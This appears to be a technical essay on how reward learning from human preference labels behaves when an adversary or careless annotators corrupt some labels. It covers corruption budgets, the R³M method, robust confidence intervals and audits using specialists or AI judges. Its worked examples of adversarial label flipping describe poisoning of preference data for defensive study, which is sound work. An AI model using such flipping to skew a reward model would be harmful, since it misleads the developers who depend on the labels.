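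The approach can fail when the scale of the ordinary noise is also unknown. Suppose nine in ten measurements are 0 and the rest are 21. If all are genuine, the true average is 2.1. But the genuine measurements might always be 0, with an adversary responsible for just over a tenth of the data. Then there is no noise, and the true average is 0. A known limit on either the noise or the corruption would make a good estimate possible, but Jain and colleagues show that without one, no method can do well in both cases.

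The theorems about preferences mostly avoid this problem by assuming that the curve relating reward gaps to choice probabilities is known, which fixes how noisy clean labels are. A team that must estimate both the curve's shape and the corruption rate may face the same ambiguity.

### Offline data with good coverage

Choosing a policy from a fixed dataset can be harder than estimating one quantity, because the policy may depend on comparisons that are rare in the data. But knowing the budget can be unnecessary when coverage is uniform, meaning that the data cover every direction of the feature space well. Zhang and colleagues prove this for numerical rewards, using an algorithm that estimates the value of each action by robust regression and then picks the best. The algorithm uses ε only to calculate an optional penalty for actions that the data cover poorly, and it can omit that penalty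 when coverage is uniform.

Zhang and colleagues require that the regression routine not need ε either. The problem of not knowing ε therefore moves to the regression step, and Jain and colleagues left that problem open for their own approach. The bound is also useful only if ε is no larger than the variation in the least covered direction, which again rules out more than 20 features at 5% corruption.

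### Offline data with thin coverage

Zhang and colleagues prove for numerical rewards that, without full coverage, no algorithm can do well on both clean and corrupted data unless it is told which it has, but the idea also applies to preferences.

Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 comparisons pit answer A against answer B, and 7,500 of those labels favour A. The other 90,000 pit B against a standard answer, and B wins 75% of them. Two histories could explain the labels on A and B:

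- The data are clean, and people prefer A 75% of the time.
- Only 2,500 of the clean labels favoured A, and an adversary flipped 5,000 of the other 7,500.

The second history requires corrupting exactly 5% of the full dataset. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A is better by 1.1 in reward in the first history and worse by the same amount in the second. The labels do not distinguish the two histories. A method that reliably finds the best answer in clean data has to choose A, so it loses 1.1 in reward per answer if the second history is true. A dataset ten times as large with the same proportions would be just as ambiguous.

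A learner that knows up to 5,000 labels may be corrupted still can't tell which history is true, but it has reason to be cautious. It can choose B, because even 5,000 flips among the other 90,000 labels could not have created B's majority over the standard answer. Choosing B gives up some reward if A is better, but it avoids relying on the 10,000 labels whose result an adversary could have reversed. A method that must find the best answer whenever the data are clean cannot take this precaution.

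The original theorem gives a more extreme result for rewards between 0 and 1. If an algorithm's suboptimality gap shrinks to zero as clean data accumulate, then for any ε up to one half there is a corrupted problem on which its gap is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/4. In the proof, a fraction ε of the data covers one option, so the adversary can corrupt all the data on that option. In the running example, if only 5,000 comparisons were between A and B, the adversary could make all of them favour A even though every clean label had favoured B.

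This result also applies to the grid procedure. It could estimate how much better A is, but with 5% corruption its error bound would be too large to determine which answer to choose.

Collecting more comparisons between A and B helps. Suppose the team adds 40,000, bringing the dataset to 140,000 and the 5% budget to 7,000. If people prefer A only 25% of the time, about 12,500 of the 50,000 clean labels on this pair favour A. Even if all 7,000 corruptions flipped labels to A, A would get 19,500 and still lose. The team no longer needs to know whether the corruption rate is 0% or 5% to choose between A and B.

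Zhang and colleagues make the same point about online learners, which can try a neglected option more often. This is compatible with the √T result because He and colleagues count every loss during learning, so trying apparently bad answers counts against the learner, while Zhang and colleagues judge only the final policy. A team that collects labels before release can usually tolerate showing annotators many poor answers, and it should devote part of its labelling effort to pairs that matter but rarely appear.

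### Replacing the budget with a penalty

R³M, the method that Bukharin and colleagues propose, takes no budget. It gives every comparison its own correction, δ, and assumes that most corrections are zero:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B) + δ)

The method fits the rewards and corrections together, with a penalty λ on the total size of the corrections. Without the penalty, it could fit every label with a large correction and learn nothing about the rewards. If λ is high enough, every correction is zero and the method becomes ordinary maximum likelihood.

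The fitting algorithm alternates between updating the rewards and updating the corrections, which it computes directly from a formula. A label gets a correction only if the current model gives the recorded choice a probability below 1 − λ. The correction caps the label's influence on the rewards at λ, which could otherwise approach 1.

The researchers tried penalties of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 for language models. At 0.75, R³M corrects a label if the model gives it a probability below 25%. If every pair has a reward gap of 0.5, as in the running example, a label for the worse answer has a probability of 38%. Once the model has learned this gap, R³M would correct no labels, not even flipped ones. With a gap of 3, a label for the worse answer has a probability of 5%, and R³M would reduce its influence. Like trimming, the method works best when the gaps are large.

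Bukharin and colleagues prove an error bound with two terms, one for the number of corrupted labels divided by n, the total number of labels, and one for the number of rewards to estimate divided by n. The corruption term vanishes with more data only if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset, so it stays constant at a 5% rate. The theorem also makes these assumptions:

- There are finitely many prompts and answers, each pair with its own reward.
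- The rewards and corrections stay below fixed limits.
- The corrections are fixed before the labels are drawn, so an adversary cannot inspect the clean labels and then choose which to flip.

The constants are large too. Suppose the squared rewards sum to at most 1 and no correction exceeds 1. With 5% corruption, the bound on the average squared error in the reward gaps is at least 141, although such rewards cannot produce an error above 8.

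The theorem also doesn't show that the corrections help. It sets the penalty to 1/n in a formula that averages the fit over n labels, which is the same as λ = 1 in the fitting algorithm. The cut-off of 1 − λ is then zero, and since no label can have a probability below zero, every estimated correction is zero. The bound therefore applies to ordinary maximum likelihood. The experiments use smaller penalties, which the theorem does not cover.

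Those experiments are the better argument for R³M. On three simulated robot tasks, each with three kinds of noise at three levels, it beat ordinary reward learning in 26 of 27 settings. In one task with random noise, it raised performance from 67% to 85% of what training on the true reward achieves. The hardest test flipped 25% of the labels, choosing the pairs with the clearest differences. Across the three tasks, ordinary learning then reached 8% to 21% of true-reward performance and R³M reached 16% to 26%, so the policies still performed poorly with R³M.

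Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M with DPO on language tasks, using Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. With R³M, the win rate against the starting model rose from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summarisation. Each figure comes from 800 prompts, so gains of this size would be within sampling error if the evaluations were independent. Simple filtering, which trains a first model and drops the pairs whose labels don't clearly match that model's predictions, did slightly better than R³M on summarisation (62.6%) but much worse on dialogue (55.1%). It also took twice as much computation.

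R³M gave a correction to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that both datasets contain some noise. These percentages depend on the chosen penalty and on what the model has learned, so they cannot be used as corruption rates in another guarantee.

The user still has to choose the penalty. In the robot experiments, the researchers tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and picked the settings whose policy performed best. The chosen values covered that whole range and sometimes differed a lot between noise levels on the same task. Having more settings to choose from may have given R³M a small advantage over the baseline. A simulator can score each policy by its true reward, but a team working with human feedback would need a trusted evaluation to compare policies. If the evaluation comes from the same annotators, it will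 favour penalties that preserve their shared mistakes.

### Which settings need a budget

| Setting | Is a budget needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning, strong adversary | Yes, at least as a guess, beyond order √T flips | The adversary can hide the best answer by corrupting only the few rounds in which it appears |
| Online learning, weak adversary | No | The adversary must prepare its corruption in every round |
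| Estimating a quantity from fixed data, with a known error for each budget | No | The grid procedure comes within a factor of 3 |
| The same, with the noise scale also unknown | Yes, or a limit on the noise | Extreme values may be genuine or corrupted |
| Offline policy learning, full coverage | No, if the regression routine doesn't need one | The algorithm needs no penalty for thin data |
| Offline policy learning, thin coverage | Yes | An adversary could have reversed the few labels that decide the choice |
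| R³M | No, but the user must choose a penalty | The penalty decides which labels lose influence, and the theorem does not cover the values used in practice |

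## Stating an error bound when the budget is unknown

The grid procedure in the previous section gives a good estimate without using the corruption rate. To report how far off that estimate may be, a team also needs a certificate, which is a stated error bound that holds with a stated probability. An adaptive method doesn't supply one, because its error still depends on the unknown rate.

The median of a set of measurements is the simplest example. Suppose a share ε of 100,000 measurements comes from an arbitrary source, as in Huber contamination, and the rest come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. Anyone can compute the median without knowing ε, but the bound on its error depends on ε. In *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, Luo and Gao (2024) give a bound of about 2.57 × (1.36/√n + ε) for n measurements, which holds with 95% probability. That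 is 0.011 if the data are clean, 0.037 if ε is 1% and 0.14 if ε is 5%.

Estimating ε from the data and putting the estimate into the formula doesn't work, because ε is not identifiable under Huber contamination. Different values of ε can produce exactly the same distribution of data, since the bad source may produce anything, including points that look just like clean ones. Data with 1% contamination could equally be data with 5% contamination, if four-fifths of the bad source's points followed the clean process. Measurements very far from the rest can show that ε is above some level, but no dataset can show that ε is below a given level. An interval guaranteed to contain the true mean whenever ε is at most 5% therefore has to allow for 5% every time, even when the data are clean.

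### The price of not knowing ε

Luo and Gao work out how short such an interval can be. If the analyst knows ε, the best length is of order 1/√n + ε. If the analyst knows only that ε is at most 5%, it is of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

With clean data the second term disappears, but the first remains and shrinks slowly. Halving 1/√(log n) means raising the number of measurements n to the fourth power, for example from 100,000 to 10²⁰, whereas halving 1/√n takes only four times as many measurements.

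These formulas omit constants, and one of them treats the 5% limit as a constant. Luo and Gao also prove a version that keeps the limit, ε_max. For clean data, it gives a length of order 1/√n + ε_max/√(log(n·ε_max² + e)), where e is about 2.718. The table shows the result for 100,000 clean measurements, without the remaining constants.

| What the analyst knows about ε | Order of the shortest valid interval |
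|---|---|
| It is zero | 0.003 |
| At most 0.3% | 0.006 |
| At most 1% | 0.009 |
| At most 5% | 0.024 |

If we can't rule out that 5% of the measurements are bad, the interval is about eight times as long as it would be for data known to be clean. Most of the added length is due to the 5% limit being so loose. A limit of order 1/√n, here about 316 bad measurements, would lengthen the interval by no more than a constant factor.

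An analyst could instead use the median's error bound with ε set to 5%, which is also valid for any smaller ε. By the same formulas, this gives a length of order 0.053, so the best adaptive interval is only about half as long. On 100,000 clean measurements, the formula for the explicit interval that Luo and Gao construct for the 5% limit gives a length of about 1, while the median with the 5% bound gives 0.28. Their adaptive interval becomes shorter only for datasets far larger than anyone will collect. For a realistic dataset, it is better to find a defensible limit on ε and use it.

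### Two explanations for the same data

The lower bound on the length comes from two explanations that the data can't separate. In the clean explanation, every measurement comes from a normal distribution with mean 0. In the contaminated explanation, the mean is r, and a bad source supplies 5% of the data in just the right places to hide the shift. With φ for the standard normal density, the bad source would need the density

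20φ(x) − 19φ(x − r)

Mixing 5% of this with 95% of the shifted distribution gives exactly φ(x), the density in the clean explanation.

The trick fails only where the expression is negative, which happens far out on the right. A distribution with a higher mean has more extreme values there, and eventually 95% of its density exceeds the density the clean explanation predicts. The bad source can't correct this excess because it can only add points. For r = 0.01, the expression is negative only above about 5.1, and a clean measurement exceeds that value about once in seven million tries. A set of 100,000 will almost certainly contain no such value, so any interval that is valid under both explanations must contain both 0 and 0.01, although 0.01 is three times the standard error of the mean. More data help only by including more extreme values, and the largest of n normal measurements grows like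 √(log n), which is why the bound contains a logarithm.

Luo and Gao's interval uses the same fact in the other direction. At least about 95% of the measurements are genuine, so a bad source can't hide the many large values that a much higher mean would produce. For each cut-off, the analyst counts the measurements above it and rules out every mean that would have put clearly more there. The lower tail rules out means that are too low in the same way. The interval contains the means that no cut-off rules out. Cut-offs far out in the tail are the most informative when contamination is rare. If a bad source has filled a tail with fake values, cut-offs in that tail rule out fewer means, but the means they do rule out are still wrong. The interval therefore tends to get shorter as ε falls, even though the analyst doesn't supply ε.

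All this depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution. For the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the corresponding density is never negative for shifts up to about 0.05. The two explanations therefore match exactly, and Luo and Gao prove that the interval can't shrink to zero even with unlimited clean data. The same happens with normal data if the analyst knows the standard deviation only to within a factor of two, or if the adversary can remove genuine points as well as add false ones. In all these cases, an analyst who knew ε could still get a length of order 1/√n + ε. The last case is the most relevant to human feedback, since flipping a label removes a genuine vote and adds a false one.

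### Many dimensions

A reward model has many parameters, so a certificate for it would be a region in many dimensions. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, construct such a region for the mean of a normal distribution in d dimensions, again with a 5% limit on ε. The smallest possible diameter of the region is of order 1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)), much as in one dimension. They achieve it by projecting the data onto every direction, computing the one-dimensional bound for each, and keeping the points that satisfy all the bounds.

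Checking every direction takes time exponential in d, and evidence suggests that no fast method can replace it. Diakonikolas and colleagues study statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, as many standard methods do. To reach a diameter of order 1/√m, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many averages or averages so precise that the required number of samples grows like d to a power proportional to m. A smaller region requires a larger m, so these requirements soon become impractical.

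They also give an algorithm that roughly matches this limit. It starts from a robust estimate of the mean, then uses linear programming to look for weights on the data points. The weighted data's low-order moments (averages of products of coordinates) must match those of a normal distribution centred on the estimate. The region is smaller when the algorithm has to discount less data to find a match. The published version uses dᵐ samples and matches an even number of moments no larger than m/4, so it needs at least d⁸ samples to match any, which is 100 million in ten dimensions. Estimating the mean itself without knowing ε is much easier, since fast algorithms already do it with an error of order √(d/n) + ε.

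### Assumptions that shorten the interval

Under stronger assumptions about the errors, not knowing the budget can widen the error bound much less. The most favourable result concerns linear models, in which a numerical response is a weighted sum of features plus noise. Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, assume that contamination affects only the noise and is independent of the features. Their interval for a single weight has length of order 1/((1 − ε)√n), which is the best possible order even when ε is known. Contamination of 5% lengthens the interval by about 5%, and contamination of 50% doubles it.

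With a single feature, the method tests each candidate weight by subtracting its prediction from the responses and taking the signs of what remains. At the true weight only noise remains, and its sign is unrelated to the feature, no matter how the noise is distributed. The average of the sign times the feature should then be close to zero, within a margin that doesn't depend on ε. The interval contains every weight that passes this test. The full method uses a smooth version of the sign and first removes the influence of the other features. In simulations with 20 features and up to 80% contamination, the intervals contained the true weight at least the intended 95% of the time.

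The independence assumption is essential. Xie and colleagues show that if contamination can depend on the feature, a weight of 0 with clean data can be indistinguishable from a weight of 0.07 with 40% contamination, however much data is collected. Misclicks might be independent of what the answers say, but annotators who fall for fluent wrong answers make errors that depend on it. The theorem also requires n to be much larger than the square of the number of features, so 100,000 observations would allow far fewer than 316 features. It applies to numerical responses, not choices between two answers.

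A milder assumption is that the contamination happens before measurement. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, give the example of a sequencing experiment that includes some cells of the wrong type but measures every cell with the same kind of random error. The adversary chooses which cells get in but can't affect the instrument. Under this assumption, if the noise level is known and the data are clean, the best interval has a length of order n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. If the noise level is unknown, the length can't shrink faster than n^(−1/8), so halving it takes at least 256 times as much.

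For numerical ratings, this model might fit an honest rater who opened the wrong answer, but not one who types arbitrary numbers. The analyst also has to commit to the assumption in advance. Wang and colleagues prove that a procedure valid for all Huber contamination can't achieve the shorter length, even when the contamination is of the milder kind.

### The range for yes-or-no labels

Preference labels are harder to handle than measurements because a single false label can't stand out as an extreme value. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, give an example in which 10% of answers are yes and 90% are no. The clean answers could also be 10% yes, or they could all be no, with a bad source supplying every yes. If the analyst can't rule out 10% contamination, a valid interval for the true share of yes answers must contain both 0 and 0.1, however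 many answers there are.

The same reasoning gives a range for any set of labels. Suppose a share q of the labels on some comparison favours answer A. Let p be the share that clean labelling would give, and s the share of the bad source's labels that favour A. Then

q = (1 − ε)p + εs

Nobody knows s, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the bad source always favours B, then s = 0 and p = q/(1 − ε). If it always favours A, then s = 1 and p = (q − ε)/(1 − ε). So p lies between

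(q − ε)/(1 − ε) and q/(1 − ε)

and every value in between is possible. Sampling error widens the range a little, by about 0.003 at each end for 100,000 labels, but more labels can't make it any narrower than this.

Suppose all 100,000 comparisons in the running example are between answers from the same two models, A and B, with the same reward gap each time, and 52% of the labels favour A. If an adversary may flip up to a share ε of the labels after seeing them, as in the last column of the table, p can be anywhere from q − ε to q + ε.

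| Limit on ε | True share for A, Huber contamination | True share for A, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.515 to 0.525 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| 3% | 0.505 to 0.536 | 0.49 to 0.55 |
| 5% | 0.495 to 0.547 | 0.47 to 0.57 |

With a limit of 5%, the labels don't determine which answer people prefer. With a limit of 3%, they do under Huber contamination, but not if an adversary chooses the flips. Under Huber contamination, A is the true winner if ε is smaller than A's lead over B, which is 4 percentage points here. If an adversary chooses the flips, ε must be smaller than half the lead, because each flip moves a vote from one answer to the other. A larger lead tolerates much more corruption. If 62% of the labels favour A, as with a reward gap of 0.5, the thresholds are 24% and 12%.

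Even a small uncertainty about p can matter after training. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share between 0.495 and 0.547 corresponds to a reward gap between −0.02 and 0.19. With β = 0.1, as in the first section, the best policy multiplies A's odds against B by a factor between 0.8 and 6.7, compared with 2.2 if the labels are taken at face value.

Cho and colleagues identify two situations in which the range is much narrower. One is when the labels are nearly unanimous. If all 100,000 labels favour B, the true share for A is below about 0.00015 with 95% confidence for any ε under one half, because a bad source in Huber's model can't selectively remove votes for A. An adversary who chooses which labels to flip could remove them, so the bound doesn't hold in that case.

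The other situation is contamination that affects whole groups of labels. Suppose each of the 200 annotators either labels cleanly throughout or is entirely unreliable. The analyst can then treat each annotator's total out of 500 as one observation. Clean totals cluster around the same value, so false totals can again stand out in the tail. If all the annotators are in fact clean and the true share is near one half, the best interval has a length of order 0.012, even though the analyst doesn't know ε. This approach suits a dataset where the main worry is a few fraudulent annotators. But it requires every clean annotator to favour A with the same probability, which isn't the case when their tastes differ.

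### Where the limit has to come from

In the 52% example, the choice between A and B depends on whether ε is below 4%. The labels can't determine this, so the limit on ε has to come from outside the data.

None of these theorems covers a reward model or a fine-tuned policy, so extending this conclusion to trained systems is an inference. The simplest reward model, with a single reward gap to learn, is exactly the yes-or-no case. A method that could certify any reward model from its labels alone would also have to certify that one, which is impossible. Larger models may allow some checks. Labels that compare A with B, B with C and A with C have to be consistent with one set of rewards, so corruption that breaks this consistency could be detectable, but corruption that follows a different, equally consistent set of rewards would not be.

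A team can still publish a conditional bound, such as "A is better if at most 3% of the labels come from a bad source". To drop the condition, the team needs evidence about the labelling process, such as records that show the most errors each cause could have produced, or an audit against trusted labels. The evidence only has to put an upper limit on the corruption rate. If A leads by 4 points, that limit must be below 4%, or below 2% if someone may have chosen which labels to flip, with some margin for sampling error.

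## Auditing labels against trusted answers

A team can get the missing limit on ε by auditing a sample of its labels. More careful people judge the sampled pairs again, and the errors they find limit how many there can be in the whole dataset. For a finished dataset, the audit has five steps:

1. Write down what counts as a corrupted label.
2. Fix the sample size, then draw that many labels at random from the final dataset.
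3. Get a trusted label for each sampled pair from a costlier process that doesn't see the original label.
4. Compute an upper confidence limit on the share of corrupted labels.
5. Compare the limit with the budget.

The limit holds however the errors cluster because the audited labels are drawn at random. A dishonest annotator can choose which labels to falsify but can't know which ones will be audited.

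### What counts as an error

An auditor can't apply the theorems' definition of corruption to a single label, because nobody recorded the label that the clean process would have produced. Counting every label for the worse answer as corrupted would also be wrong, because the clean process also produces many such labels.

A more workable rule counts a label as an error only if the labelling instructions clearly rule it out, as when it favours a wrong medication dose over a right one. This rule misses careless clicks on close pairs, where either choice is defensible. It also counts some labels that the Bradley-Terry model treats as clean, since under that model 5% of clean labels favour the worse answer even at a gap of 3. The audited rate is therefore only a substitute for the corruption rate, and a team that relies on it should say so. The examples below treat the two rates as equal.

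The more expensive process might be two specialists with reference works and no deadline, plus a third who settles their disagreements. They should not see the original label, because Recchia and colleagues found that people tend to accept an answer they have already seen.

Some pairs will still have no trusted answer. If the specialists find 80 errors in 1,000 labels and can't settle another 100, the error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 8% to 18%. Dropping the unsettled pairs gives 8.9%, but this assumes that annotators err on them as often as on the rest. Models of annotator behaviour can sometimes narrow the range, but they require further assumptions.

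### From errors to a limit

Suppose the specialists settle every pair and find 80 errors in 1,000. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to compute an exact interval for a proportion, gives a 95% confidence interval of 6.4% to 9.9%, or 6,400 to 9,900 of the 100,000 labels. Even the lower end is above the budget of 5,000, so the audit result is inconsistent with that budget.

Only the upper end of the confidence interval matters for supporting a budget, so the table uses one-sided upper limits, which fall below the true rate in at most 5% of audits. It shows the most errors an audit can find and still support a 5% budget, and how often a dataset that meets the budget would pass.

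| Labels audited | Most errors allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 3% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 28% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 94% | 41% |
| 2,000 | 83 | over 99% | 66% |

In the previous section's 52% example, A is the true winner under Huber contamination if ε is below 4%. An audit of 1,000 labels can show that ε is below 4% only if it finds at most 29 errors. An audit of 200 labels would usually fail to show this, even for a dataset whose ε is well below 4%.

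An audit can support a small corruption budget only if it finds almost no errors. RCDB can tolerate about 316 flips in 100,000 rounds, a rate of 0.32%, without worsening the order of its regret on clean data. To support the claim that the true rate is below that limit, an audit needs about 950 labels if it finds no errors and about 1,500 if it finds one. Even if the true rate is 0.1%, well below the limit, an audit of 950 labels has only a 39% chance of finding no errors.

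The team has to choose the sample size before auditing because the confidence interval is otherwise invalid, as *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out. A team that keeps auditing until the limit drops below 5% has many chances to pass by luck.

### Auditors who make mistakes

Specialists make mistakes too. Sensitivity is the chance that an auditor flags a corrupted label, and specificity is the chance that the auditor passes a clean one. If a share ε of the labels is corrupted, the share that the auditors flag is

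flagged = sensitivity × ε + (1 − specificity) × (1 − ε)

Solving this for ε gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect medical tests:

ε = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the auditors flag 17% of the sample, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The true corruption rate is then (0.17 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or 10%. Out of 1,000 labels, 100 are corrupted, and the auditors flag 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 clean ones. If the specificity is 0.85 instead, the same 17% implies a true rate of only about 3%, because most of the flags are false alarms. Lowering the specificity by five points therefore moves the estimate from twice the 5% budget to below it.

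The team therefore has to measure the auditors' error rates, and the interval has to include the uncertainty in those measurements. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise the usual practice of treating both rates as known. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for an interval that includes this uncertainty. With 1,000 audited labels and exactly known error rates, the 10% estimate has an interval of about 7% to 13%. If the team estimated the rates from 100 labels known to be corrupted and 100 known to be clean, the formula gives 0% to 17%.

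Most of the added width comes from uncertainty about the specificity, since most labels are clean. Testing the auditors on more clean labels than corrupted ones would narrow the interval. One way to get known corrupted labels is to flip labels that are clearly right, but these planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. For example, if the auditors catch 80% of planted errors but only 50% of real ones, using the 80% figure would underestimate the corruption rate. With a specificity of 90% and a flag rate of 17%, the estimate would be 10% when the true rate is 17.5%.

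A team that can only put limits on the error rates can report the range of true rates those limits allow. For example, if sensitivity is between 0.7 and 0.9 and specificity is between 0.88 and 0.92, a flag rate of 17% implies a true rate between 6% and 15%, before sampling error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such limits into its estimates for AI judges.

For very small budgets, specificity becomes the main obstacle. At a specificity of 0.99, auditors would flag about 10 of 950 clean labels, so the audit would almost always flag at least one label. A second, more careful review of the flagged labels can remove these false alarms, but it can't find corrupted labels that the auditors passed.

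A more basic failure occurs when the same fluent wrong answers fool both annotators and auditors. The auditors then flag the resulting labels no more often than clean ones, so the audit contains no information about them, and a larger sample doesn't help. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula breaks down when a test is as likely to flag a true case as a false one, because the denominator is then zero. The team needs auditors who can check the facts another way, such as by running the code or looking up the dose.

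### AI judges as auditors

Specialists are expensive, but an AI judge can check all 100,000 labels cheaply. The share of labels it flags isn't a reliable estimate of the corruption rate, even if the judge usually agrees with people. Suppose specialists audit 1,000 random labels and find 80 errors. The judge flags 60 of those 80, and also 65 of the 920 labels that the specialists passed. It therefore flags 12.5% of the labels, while the specialists found errors in 8%. Yet it agrees with the specialists on 91.5% of the labels, slightly less than the 92% agreement of a judge that never flagged anything.

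Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a small human sample with many machine labels and still get a valid interval, whatever the machine's errors. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a form that, for an audit, amounts to

estimate = human error rate in the sample + λ × (AI flag rate in the rest of the data − AI flag rate in the sample)

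The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. For any fixed λ, the judge's bias cancels on average, because the same bias affects both flag rates. In the example, the judge flags 12.5% of the sample. If it flags 12% of the other labels, the sample probably contains slightly more errors than the rest, so the formula lowers the estimate.

| Weight λ | Estimated error rate | 95% margin |
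|---|---|---|
| 0 (specialists only) | 8.0% | ±1.7 points |
| 1 | 7.5% | ±1.8 points |
| 0.46 | 7.8% | ±1.4 points |

At full weight, the judge makes the estimate slightly less precise. *PPI++* (2023) describes a way to choose the weight from the data, which gives about 0.46 here. With that weight, the estimate is as precise as one from about 1,450 specialist labels alone, so the AI judge saves about 450 specialist labels.

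How much a judge saves depends on its correlation with the specialists, not on how often it agrees with them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. The judge in the example has a squared correlation of 0.31. Arawjo's software also does not report results based on fewer than 15 human labels.

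In practice, savings have often been small or absent. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared AI judges with workers' ratings. Full-weight correction made the typical error up to 1.8 times as large as with human ratings alone, and with a tuned weight the error was 0.96 to 1.02 times as large.

The alternative is to treat the AI judge as an imperfect auditor and apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to its flags. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with direct human auditing for answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Each of eight models judged the other seven, giving 56 pairings. Even if AI judgements were free, only 6 of these pairings would need fewer human labels than a direct audit. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, it was right 84% of the time, but measuring its error rates well enough would take four times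 as many human labels as checking the answers directly. On a test with images, none of the pairings saved human labels.

Lee and colleagues' evidence is closer to preference labels. They tested seven AI judges on votes from Chatbot Arena and found that human labels alone would give a more precise estimate than any of the judges. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini gave an advantage. These results suggest that a team should run a small pilot audit before deciding whether the judge is worth using.

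The method corrects the AI judge only towards the human auditors' verdicts, so no choice of weight removes a bias that the judge shares with the auditors. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) illustrates how hard such a bias is to identify. In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, people tended to score longer summaries higher. Correcting an AI judge for its preference for length therefore made it worse at finding the summaries that people rated best. We can't tell from the data whether length made the summaries better or merely impressed the raters.

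### Auditing by annotator, supplier, date and topic

A low overall corruption rate can hide a heavily corrupted part of the dataset. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 comparisons concern safety, and half of their labels are corrupted, while the labels on the other 98,000 comparisons are all clean. The overall rate is 1%, so a uniform audit of 1,000 labels would find about 10 errors, well within a 5% budget. All of those errors would be among the roughly 20 audited labels that concern safety. An auditor would see this by sorting the results by topic, but not from the total.

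Milder damage could escape notice even after sorting. If 10% of the safety labels were corrupted, the audit would find about two errors among 20, which is compatible with any rate from 1% to 32%. A stratified audit solves this by dividing the labels into groups and drawing a separate random sample from each. If it sampled 200 safety labels and found that 50% were wrong, the interval would be 43% to 57%. That result would also rule out Huber contamination at 1%, because Huber contamination requires the bad source to affect about the same share of every large group.

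To get the overall error rate, the team must weight each group's error rate by the group's share of the dataset. Suppose safety labels make up 2% of the dataset, and the team audits 200 of them along with 800 other labels. If it finds 100 errors among the safety labels and none among the others, the overall rate is 2% × 50%, or 1%. Dividing the 100 errors by all 1,000 audited labels would incorrectly give 10%.

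Oversampling small groups makes the overall estimate less precise. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points with equal samples from every group and 2.5 with samples proportional to group size. A reasonable compromise is to sample in proportion to size but set a minimum for important groups, such as safety.

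The number of labels to audit rises quickly with the number of groups. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 5% of one topic's labels are corrupted takes at least 59 audited labels with no errors. Doing this for 20 topics takes 1,180 labels, but each topic's 5% limit then has its own 5% chance of being wrong. Keeping the chance that any limit is wrong below 5% takes 117 error-free labels per topic, or 2,340 in all.

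Grouping audited labels by annotator can reveal who isn't reading the answers, even with very small samples, because these people make so many errors. A uniform audit of 1,000 labels includes about five from each of the 200 annotators. On clear pairs, someone who clicks at random has an 81% chance of making at least two errors in five. For an annotator with a 2% error rate, the chance is 0.4%, so flagging everyone with two or more errors would wrongly flag about one honest annotator. A fresh sample from each flagged annotator can show whether the high error rate persists.

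Grouping labels by supplier can reveal a poor batch of contractors, and grouping them by date can reveal a software fault. An AI judge can also help in such audits. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) apply prediction-powered inference within groups in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. They expect the largest gains when the judge is much more accurate on some groups than on others.

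### Seeded items with known answers

A team can mix pairs with known answers into the annotators' tasks instead of re-labelling past work. Crowdsourcing researchers call these pairs gold questions. With them, the team can check every annotator continuously without having a specialist review each label.

Seeded items can also measure carelessness on close pairs, which re-labelling misses. Suppose an annotator reads most pairs properly but clicks at random on 20% of them. A random click differs from the clean label half the time, however close the pair is, so about 10% of the annotator's ordinary labels will be corrupted. About 10% of the answers to clear seeded items will be wrong for the same reason. The error rate on seeded items therefore estimates the corruption from random clicking, if annotators are equally careless on both kinds of item.

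*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seeded items separate careful annotators from careless ones. Ninety Prolific participants picked the safer of two answers in nine pairs, two of which were checks. Half the participants got hidden checks, which were ordinary pairs with very clear answers. For the others, the same two pairs contained an instruction to select a particular response. The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven pairs.

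| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Open instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

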